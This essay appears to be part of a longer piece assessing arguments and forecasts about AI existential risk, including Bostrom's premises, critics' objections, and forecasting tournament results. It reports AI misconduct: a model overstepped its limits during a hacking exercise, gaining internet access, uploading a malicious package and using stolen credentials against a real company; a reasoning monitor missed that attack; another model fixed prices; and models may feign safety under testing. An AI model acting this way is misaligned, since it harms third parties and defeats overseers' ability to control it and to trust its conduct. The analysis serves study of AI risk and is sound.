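The best evidence that fear of AI can harm people comes from Ozy Brennan, a sympathetic member of the rationalist community. This community formed around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think better, and many of its members expect AI to cause human extinction unless somebody prevents it. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups in the community with very strange beliefs. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups. One group, Leverage Research, set out to find a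 complete theory of psychology and ended up in factions that fought each other with occult rituals. Brennan links another, a loose group nicknamed the Zizians, to six violent deaths.

Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that a cult's beliefs were the core of the problem, whereas academics often treat the beliefs as a pretext and look for the real cause in isolation or a manipulative leader. Brennan traces the Zizians' violence to an obscure version of decision theory in which people should always escalate when threatened, but calls any account of the group speculative because the group has no former members to ask.

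AI contributed mainly because the stakes were so high. Some people who were poor, unwell or out of work came to believe that humanity was about to die and that they lacked the skills to help, so they joined any project that would take them. One person who knew the Zizians well said that the story gave every action great meaning. This was empowering, but it could also make people obsess over whether they were bad.

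The same belief had very different effects at Benton House, the first rationalist group house. Mike Blume arrived lonely, depressed and unemployed. He got out of bed because he thought the future of the universe depended on his learning to program, and he became a programmer who gives money to charity. Brennan attributes the difference largely to what people did all day. Groups that wrote code, published papers or built a giant dome in the desert tended to stay healthy, while groups that spent ten hours at a time on each other's psychology tended not to. Even within Leverage, teams with practical goals, such as the one that developed a cryptocurrency, did better than the rest.

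This shows that the belief can contribute to serious harm, but not how often it does. Brennan looked for groups that had gone wrong, and nobody has a comparable count for other communities of ambitious young people. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, "just more interestingly dysfunctional". Brennan also observes that the clearest cases of rationalists being right, such as their early alarm about the coronavirus, concern the outside world rather than human nature. Forecasts about AI also concern the outside world, so Leverage's failed psychology is only weak evidence against them.

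Brennan advises keeping friends outside the group, keeping work separate from housing and therapy, and ruling out some acts, such as murder, however good the argument for them seems. People can follow all of this advice without changing their minds about AI.

### Who gives the warnings in 2026

Even in 2016, some believers did not look like cranks. Cegłowski mentioned Stephen Hawking, and Graves listed ten AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, to show why he thought the outward signs looked good. Since then, the warnings have spread to people with far more authority. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Hinton, a founder of the field, said at the same event that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.

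On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always control AI. *Qiushi*, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published an essay that month warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said the essay contained the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

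Anyone who assigned a prediction a lower probability in 2016 because its supporters seemed strange has to raise that probability in 2026, now that respectable people support it too. How much to raise it depends on what one compares the movement with. A lone crank or a small cult rarely wins over a prime minister, so those comparisons are now much weaker. Successful religions do win over rulers and professors, and they can do so without new evidence, as Christianity did when Rome adopted it without any new evidence for the Resurrection.

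It therefore matters why people changed their minds. Hinton became alarmed in 2023 after seeing what the newest language models could do, so he was responding to evidence about machines. The *Qiushi* essay is some evidence against the theory that these fears are a remnant of Christianity, since a Chinese communist journal is unlikely to have inherited Christian ideas. But its writers could have picked up the warning from Western researchers.

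That possibility also limits how much the four warnings count together. If each had a likelihood ratio of 3 (an invented figure) and they were independent, they would multiply the odds by 81. If Burnham's advisers and the Chinese essayists were largely repeating what researchers like Hinton and Christiano say, the combined ratio would be much closer to 3. Treating the warnings as independent in that case would be the same mistake as counting one cult trait eleven times, but in the opposite direction.

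Some speakers also gain if people think AI is powerful. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, mocks chief executives who promise that AGI will soon bring utopia, for a price that Altman put at seven trillion dollars. Warnings can also attract investors, because a machine that might take over the world sounds powerful. Strict safety rules may also keep out smaller rivals. Suppose an executive would warn of disaster 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 45 per cent of the time if it were not, while a scientist with nothing to sell would do so 50 and 10 per cent of the time. With these invented figures, the likelihood ratio is 1.3 for the executive's warning and 5 for the scientist's.

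A financial interest makes a warning less informative, but it doesn't make it false. It also isn't obvious that executives profit from frightening people, since fear can also bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades denying that their product was deadly. Hinton's warning is harder to explain by commercial interest, because he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

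The others have interests too. Christiano has spent much of his career on making AI safe, work that becomes more important if people think AI is dangerous. Burnham wants Britain to lead an international agreement, and the Chinese party wants control over any powerful technology. The sceptics need the same scrutiny. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and has long dismissed the danger, worked for Meta for over a decade before founding an AI company.

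## Objections to the content of the case for AI risk

Cegłowski listed eleven objections to the argument itself before turning to cults and religions, and Graves answered all eleven. Cegłowski spoke in October 2016 and Graves replied in January 2017, years before chatbots could hold a sensible conversation, so later events have tested some of their claims.

### Bostrom's argument in six premises

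In his Idle Words talk, Cegłowski reduced the argument of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is an ordinary arrangement of matter, and a computer could in principle reproduce what it does.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no law of physics caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
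5. A machine mind would work at the speed of electronics, and would not need decades to grow up and go to school.
6. Whatever goals it had, the machine would want to improve itself, and would do so again and again.

Once a machine reaches human-level intelligence, it no longer needs people to design its successor. The result is an intelligence explosion, in which the machine soon becomes far more intelligent than people. It can then talk them into giving it access to factories or the internet.

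The first four premises are about what is possible, and the last two are about how fast it could happen. Bostrom needs two more claims to argue that the machine would do harm. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The second is instrumental convergence, that a machine with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.

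The sixth premise is also stronger than the argument needs. If companies use AI to build better AI because it is profitable, the argument doesn't require the AI to want anything.

### A word with several meanings

Cegłowski complained that "intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, understanding people, command of language or accurate prediction. He said nobody knows whether it is a single quantity that can keep rising. He also said that human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, and that a much more intelligent being might sink into despair.

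In MIRI's reply, Graves said that an argument is invalid if a word changes its meaning partway through, but not merely because the word is vague. He knew of no place where Bostrom had changed a word's meaning in this way. He thought people could make the argument without the word "intelligence". Humans are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, and the abilities responsible must have evolved for other purposes. Graves concluded that some problem-solving abilities are very general. The same abilities, he said, help with planning and invention, and so with winning conflicts.

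Researchers have since measured particular abilities without agreeing on what intelligence is. AI systems have overtaken experts at one task after another, which weakens the objection that despair might hold an intelligent machine back. The objection that intelligence is poorly defined is harder to dismiss. Most of the measurements cover tasks with clear answers, and a critic can fairly ask why progress on those tasks should carry over to all the abilities a machine would need to take control.

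### A mind without a body

Cegłowski argued that a very intelligent AI might fail to control people. Stephen Hawking, he said, could know a great deal about cats and still be unable to get his own cat into a carrier. An AI on a server would have the same problem with people, he argued, because it could act only by talking to them. If it were clever enough, it might understand people no better than people understand cats.

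Graves replied that an internet connection is enough in a modern economy. Software can trade shares, open email accounts, hire freelancers, rent computers and copy its own code, and it could pay someone to put the cat in the carrier. People are also easier to influence than cats, because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI can persuade people. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. The table gives the average change of opinion relative to that of people who had chatted about something else.

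| Persuader | Points moved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 10 |
| AI | About 13 |

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

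These results count against the cat analogy, since a program with no body changed what people thought and what they did with their money. But the AI's advantage came from making more claims, and apparently not from understanding people better. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it to human speed, it made 12 and did only as well as the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Temporarily changing someone's view of a policy is also much easier than persuading an engineer to hand over a factory.

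A machine may not need to persuade anyone. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The model tried to open an email account, which was on Graves's list of things a program could do online. It needed a phone number to do so and looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a free email service, used the account to register with the public repository that supplies most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to get into a real security company's database.

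### Complex minds and simple goals

Cegłowski did not believe that a brilliant machine would care only about making paperclips. He argued that complex minds probably have complex motives, so the machine would be more likely to write poems about paperclips than to destroy the universe. Graves answered that a machine needs a complex picture of the world to get what it wants, but what it wants can still be simple. He compared such a machine to a corporation that does complicated planning to maximise a single figure, its net present value. He added that complex goals are not necessarily humane.

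Anthropic examined four incidents of this kind, in exercises lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. It found that the models were reckless, meaning they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and that they read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong signs that it was not. Anthropic then edited the record to make those signs clearer and ran the model again from the same point. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

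A very capable system can therefore pursue a trivial goal for many hours while harming strangers, which counts against Cegłowski's objection. But these models were not paperclip maximisers. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment. Another model stopped its attack when it realised its target was real, although it continued in most re-runs. A third became much less likely to attack when Anthropic added hints that the attack was unauthorised. So several considerations affected what the models did, as Cegłowski would have expected, but none reliably prevented harm.

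### Whether AI has anything to improve

In 2016, AI was making progress by training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data. Cegłowski pointed out that a trained network is hard to understand, and that people can improve it only by retraining it on more data, not by repeatedly adjusting some part of it. Similarly, nobody can become the world's best neurosurgeon by operating on the part of their own brain that does neurosurgery.

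Graves replied that this is an obvious way in which AI may differ from people. A program that finds a faster way to do its calculations can install the change and restart. He agreed that Cegłowski might be right about the AI of the time, but thought people should work on the problem early even if superintelligence was far off.

Trained networks are still opaque in 2026, but AI now does part of the engineering work of building the next model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 per cent of the extra speed, Anthropic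 would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

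If METR is roughly right, Cegłowski was wrong to think that AI has nothing to improve repeatedly. His objection still works against a very sudden explosion. He imagined a robot comedian that rewrites itself over a weekend and is tens of thousands of times funnier by Monday, which is far more extreme than doubling a company's rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

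### Castaways and civilisations

Cegłowski argued that intelligence belongs to a civilisation more than to any one mind. He gave the example of the television series *Gilligan's Island*, in which a brilliant professor can make a radio out of coconuts, but he and his fellow castaways never build a boat. He also argued that Intel's best chip designers, if stranded on an island, would need centuries to make another microchip.

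Graves thought this counted in favour of machines, because one rack of computers could hold whole villages of Einsteins, and whatever one learned could quickly be copied to the rest.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives a better version of the objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can get drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to what other people discovered and shared. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. So we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to outdo a whole society. But Grace also guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, so her point may not make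 AI any less dangerous.

The evidence from 2026 fits her account of where power comes from. Mythos 5 got as far as it did by using an email service, a software library and login details that other people had created. Anthropic's faster progress depends on its staff and its chips. The castaway comparison fails because companies connect AI systems to more of the economy every year. None of Anthropic's incidents involved several models working together, so they do not test Graves's villages of Einsteins.

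### Sudden jumps and possible designs

Unlike Cegłowski, who wanted his audience to dismiss the danger, several later critics took it seriously but thought the case for it had gaps. One was Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whom Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) interviewed in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He considered work on AI one of the best ways to improve the long-term future. But people were giving millions of dollars and changing careers because of arguments that very few sceptical experts had examined closely.

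Garfinkel doubted the scenario he called the "brain in a box", in which a single system suddenly becomes superhuman in a world much like today's. He thought AI might instead take over more tasks each year while gradually becoming more general and independent. The first machine able to do everything a person can would already be far better than people at most tasks, and would appear among many other powerful systems. People would also see small failures before large ones. Gradual change would not guarantee safety, but it would help. He said people have handled climate change poorly but are much better off than if they had woken up one day to a different climate.

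Garfinkel also criticised the argument that, because most goals a superintelligence could have would be disastrous for people, the one that people build will probably have a disastrous goal. Suppose an airliner has 100 windows, each of which could be open or closed. Only one of the roughly 10^30 possible arrangements has every window closed, yet passengers expect to fly with them all closed. To predict which design people will build, one has to consider whether the process that produces it favours safe designs. Garfinkel noted that engineers can train AI to recognise faces or fly helicopters without writing down exact rules, and asked why they couldn't train it to follow human preferences.

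The best reply is that a test flight would reveal an open window, whereas an AI may behave well only because it is being tested. Training favours designs that look safe to the testers, and some of those may be unsafe. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that of Mythos 5. When it later tried a new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated. An AI can also understand human preferences without following them. Another Claude model fixed prices in a business exercise after describing the practice as unethical.

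So far, Garfinkel has been right that small failures would come first. Anthropic had seen milder recklessness in earlier models, and the break-ins of 2026 were serious but far from catastrophic. The break-ins also led to changes. In a re-creation of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated.

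Garfinkel's argument about windows concerns a mechanism, the process that selects a design. His case for gradual progress relies more on a base rate, because it projects forward the way AI had advanced up to 2020. That pace may change if AI takes over the work that determines it, a weakness Yudkowsky pointed out to Hanson in projections of Moore's law.

### Grace's list of gaps

Grace sets out the basic case for danger in three steps: superhuman AI will probably pursue goals, achieving those goals would probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and such systems will be able to take control from humans. She then lists gaps in each step.

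The first gap concerns what it means to have a goal, because software can produce a result without being a utility maximiser. A utility maximiser gives every possible outcome a score and always chooses the action with the highest expected score, so it could find a use for almost any resource in the universe. Grace instead imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It never looks for new ways to tidy or tries to improve itself. Businesses want AI that is predictable as well as effective, so they may stop well short of building a maximiser.

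On the second step, Grace questions Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile. He had said that a machine whose goals left out a single value, such as the dislike of boredom, might create a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose, whereas AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out noses. An AI that learned values from plenty of examples might likewise end up no further from a given person's values than other people are.

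The third step assumes that an AI would find it worthwhile to take over. Grace says that controlling the universe would help her find a good romance, but would take so much effort that the idea is laughable. An AI might need less effort, but nobody has shown that it would need little enough to make a takeover worthwhile. She also doubts that intelligence brings so much power. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule over them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

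Companies have since built agents that are much less like her tidying robot. Mythos 5 looked for money, an email account and passwords to win a hacking exercise, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Her point about effort still holds, because each of those steps took little effort and none came close to taking over the world. Defenders of the basic case can answer that a takeover will take less effort as systems improve. People will also build many AI systems, and a takeover may need to be worth the effort for only one of them.

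Grace gives the best reply to her own comparison with faces. Training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the right values until it is free to act on different ones. Nobody can yet look at an AI and see what it values in the way that anyone can see whether a face has a nose.

Grace also asks whether the basic case proves too much, since it seems to apply to corporations as well. They pursue goals that differ from society's and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end human control. A defender can reply that corporations consist of people, who work at human speed, can refuse orders and need a habitable planet. Grace answers that defenders should then include these differences in the argument and explain why they are large enough to matter. This is a fair demand. AI could remove all three restraints, but defenders still have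 to show how fast and how completely it would do so.

Her arguments about the robot and the faces describe how AI might work, while her examples of elephants, salaries and corporations serve as base rates for how seldom greater ability leads to total control. She uses another base rate when she calls the rapid destruction of the world unlikely at first sight "since no other entity has ever done that". She concludes that the danger is a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

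### How fast intelligence could grow

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then quickly become thousands of times more intelligent. A quantity that grows at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even one that doubles every two years takes 20 years. Bostrom thought superintelligence would most likely emerge within minutes to years of AI reaching the human level, and most models of such an intelligence explosion use growth that is faster than exponential.

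Bostrom's model has a simple form:

rate of improvement = research effort / difficulty

Difficulty here means the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If AI does the research, so that effort doubles whenever intelligence does, then how fast intelligence grows depends on how the difficulty changes.

| When intelligence doubles, the difficulty | Growth in intelligence |
|---|---|
| Halves | Faster than exponential, and infinite on a definite date |
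| Stays the same | Exponential |
| Doubles | The same amount every year |

Bostrom's example is of the first kind. In it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He justified the falling difficulty by supposing that computing systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort.

David Thorstad answers that the research effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. The productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on research. Drug research also became less productive. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. He expects AI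 systems that do research to run into the same trouble, because they would be fishing in the same pond.

He also expects bottlenecks. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Making nine tenths of the work ten times faster makes the whole about 5 times faster. Even if that nine tenths took no time, the whole would be only 10 times faster. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has applied similar reasoning to AI companies. As one of his readers restated it, if researchers spend half their time on things other than coding, faster coding can at most double their output.

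Thorstad also makes a weaker argument, citing work showing that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in skills such as chess, as measured by Elo ratings. But a 400-point Elo lead corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1, so a player who gains 400 points every decade also multiplies their odds against a fixed opponent by ten every decade. Whether that progress counts as steady or explosive depends on the scale, so Cegłowski's complaint that nobody has defined intelligence applies here too.

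The strongest reply is that research effort can grow fast enough to offset diminishing returns. Moore's law continued for decades despite the 18-fold fall in productivity because the industry kept increasing its effort. AI could increase effort much faster, since better AI does better research and generates revenue to run more copies. If each doubling of intelligence also doubles the number of copies, research effort quadruples, and growth is exponential even in the bottom row of the table. Thorstad's evidence about chips and drugs comes from fields where the products did little of the research.

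An AI might be dangerous well before it is a thousand times cleverer than people, so the danger does not depend on infinite growth. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may hardly matter for research that takes AI only a little beyond its present level, but he answers that a slower rise in capability gives other people and systems time to compete and react. Anyone who argues for danger without an intelligence explosion, as Carlsmith does, therefore has to explain in more detail how AI would gain control.

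METR's finding does not settle this dispute. Thorstad criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for supporting a claim about sustained growth with a single observation, the gap between what Alan Turing and an average person could design. METR's finding is also a single observation, of one year of faster progress at one company. A doubled rate could be the start of an explosion or close to the ceiling in Kwa's example.

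Thorstad's case combines base rates with mechanisms. He begins by calling the hypothesis extraordinary, an open appeal to a low prior. He then uses medicine, farming and chips, where returns have fallen, as a reference class, though one can dispute whether AI research belongs in it. His argument about bottlenecks doesn't rely on past cases, but it depends on an estimate of how much of the work will remain slow.

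### Slow adoption

Even if AI improves quickly, people may take a long time to adopt it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to change how they work, and they expect the last of these to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

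Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, considers the framework correct unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This condition shifts much of the dispute from the economy as a whole to what happens inside AI companies.

Narayanan doesn't expect a discontinuity in AI research either. In an online note, he points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They still need engineers, they ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He says this should be the default expectation for AI research too, though this base rate comes from a single profession. He also argues that people can hand over any task they understand well enough to specify, but that the work between those tasks is hard to specify and will remain a human bottleneck.

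In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) writes that he has never heard an explanation of why AI could not do any particular thing that a human can, including managing other AIs. He argues that a company that wants to automate an activity can pay enough people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the remaining human work will always be safe from automation. It is weaker against the claim that adoption will be slow, because customers, courts and regulators may insist on a human even where AI could do the job.

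Slow adoption also protects people less against accidents than against unemployment. Mythos 5 attacked outside systems during one of Anthropic's pre-release tests, so the attack didn't depend on a hospital or bank adopting it. The companies that build AI are also the best placed to use it for research.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, separates the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. His scepticism rests partly on the base rate that crazy things rarely happen. But he thinks the arguments against imminent superintelligence show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and its effects more gradual than believers expect. The best of these arguments do not dispute the direction. That description fits Thorstad's argument about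 bottlenecks and Narayanan's about slow adoption well, but it fits Grace's less well because she also questions whether AI would have dangerous goals at all.

More time is valuable only if people use it to keep control. Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is good because people can oversee AI research as long as they remain involved in enough of it. He thinks this oversight could fail if AI ran the whole process by itself, and he would rather regulate that than the amount of computing power a company uses. But a company racing its competitors has a reason to remove people from the process if they slow it down. Whether the bottleneck lasts will therefore depend partly on what companies and governments choose to do.

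## How forecasts of both kinds have turned out

People have been predicting the dates of advances in AI since the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the 95 put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever the forecaster was writing. The predictions that had already failed looked much like those that had not yet come due.

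Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates were no different from other people's. In 2016 Katja Grace found that this result came from a misread column in a spreadsheet, and they agreed. The correction doesn't change the finding that forecasts cluster around 20 years. If forecasters say "about 20 years" however far the field has got, they are about as likely to say it when AI is far away as when it is close, which gives the forecast a likelihood ratio near 1. The forecast is then almost no evidence that AI is close, and the failure of the early dates is little evidence that it is far away. Many sceptics do take those failures as evidence that AI is far away, including some who took part in the largest attempt so far to get the two sides to agree.

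### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The others were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Superforecasters tend to start from base rates and experts know more about mechanisms, so the tournament roughly compared the outside view with the inside view, though people in both groups used both.

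Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. No one would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction by 2100, so the organisers offered money for persuasive arguments, for accuracy about intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and for guessing what other participants would say, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains.

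The first two rows below come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the third from the Astral Codex Ten essay.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | About 3% |

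The two groups mostly agreed where they had a long record to work from, such as how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, but disagreed about events that have never happened. When the organisers later asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI rose only to 1 per cent. Their low original figure therefore did not mainly reflect an expectation that AI progress would stall.

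Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, recalled that many of the others suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. They also pointed to the internet, which had done less for economic growth than people predicted. McCluskey thought AI was underhyped in 2022, but he had spent so long among people who agreed with him that he was unprepared to explain why.

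Four months of discussion moved neither side much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely as the risk of an embarrassing result fell. They report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range but not short-range forecasts, and overestimated how worried other people were.

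Overestimating other people's worry looks like a bias. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, because someone who expects the danger to come from machines that don't exist yet should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

Participants also blamed the format. McCluskey thought the organisers had asked people to persuade each other on too many questions, 59 in all, and would rather have argued about a few central ones. Another participant often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten the details. Commenters on the institute's announcement noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. They added that 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, who take extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.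 The gap between the groups may therefore partly reflect who signed up.

A later and smaller project avoided some of these problems by bringing together 22 people to discuss AI alone. The worried side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent, and neither side moved far. The participants also looked for the questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most, but they expected one of the best they found to close only about a twentieth of the gap. Much of their dispute was about how soon things would go wrong, since their forecasts for the next thousand years were far closer. The worried side gave AI a 40 per cent chance of doing severe harm to humanity in that time, and the sceptics gave it 30 per cent.

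### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to the AI achievements that followed.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
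| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios together favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but this treats the results as independent, when the same advances in language models contributed to all four. A ratio of around 3 to 1 is more accurate.

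Experts' forecasts about climate technology were further off than superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

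Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

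### Why simple rules score well

The institute's explanation is that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts little change will do well on such questions even if it misses every important surprise.

Suppose 38 questions each ask whether some unusual event will happen, and four of these events happen, all of them involving AI. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference across the questions between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

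| Forecaster | The 34 other questions | The 4 AI questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects no surprises | 2% | 2% | 0.101 |
| Expects surprises everywhere | 25% | 25% | 0.115 |
| Expects surprises in AI only | 2% | 25% | 0.060 |

The first forecaster beats the second overall, despite being almost certain of the wrong answer on all four AI questions. The third does best by knowing where the simple rule would fail. Expertise in a field can provide that knowledge, but the climate results show that experts may also predict a break that doesn't happen.

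Forecasters who extend a trend also have to choose which trend to extend. If something has gone from 1 to 2 to 4, the no-change rule predicts 4, a straight line through the last two points predicts 6, and a constant doubling time predicts 8. The differences are small at first but grow with every step, so the choice matters a great deal for AI, though it matters little for most quantities.

This also helps explain why the correlations between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views of the long-run risks were all close to zero. The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to identify whose long-range judgement to trust. But people who recognise that hydrogen prices move slowly may be little better than others at judging whether a superintelligence would kill anyone. With only 38 questions, the study could also have missed a modest correlation.

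More forecasts are due to be resolved in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 if he hasn't.

### The expert panel

The institute now gathers forecasts about AI far more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere who answer new questions every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer them too.

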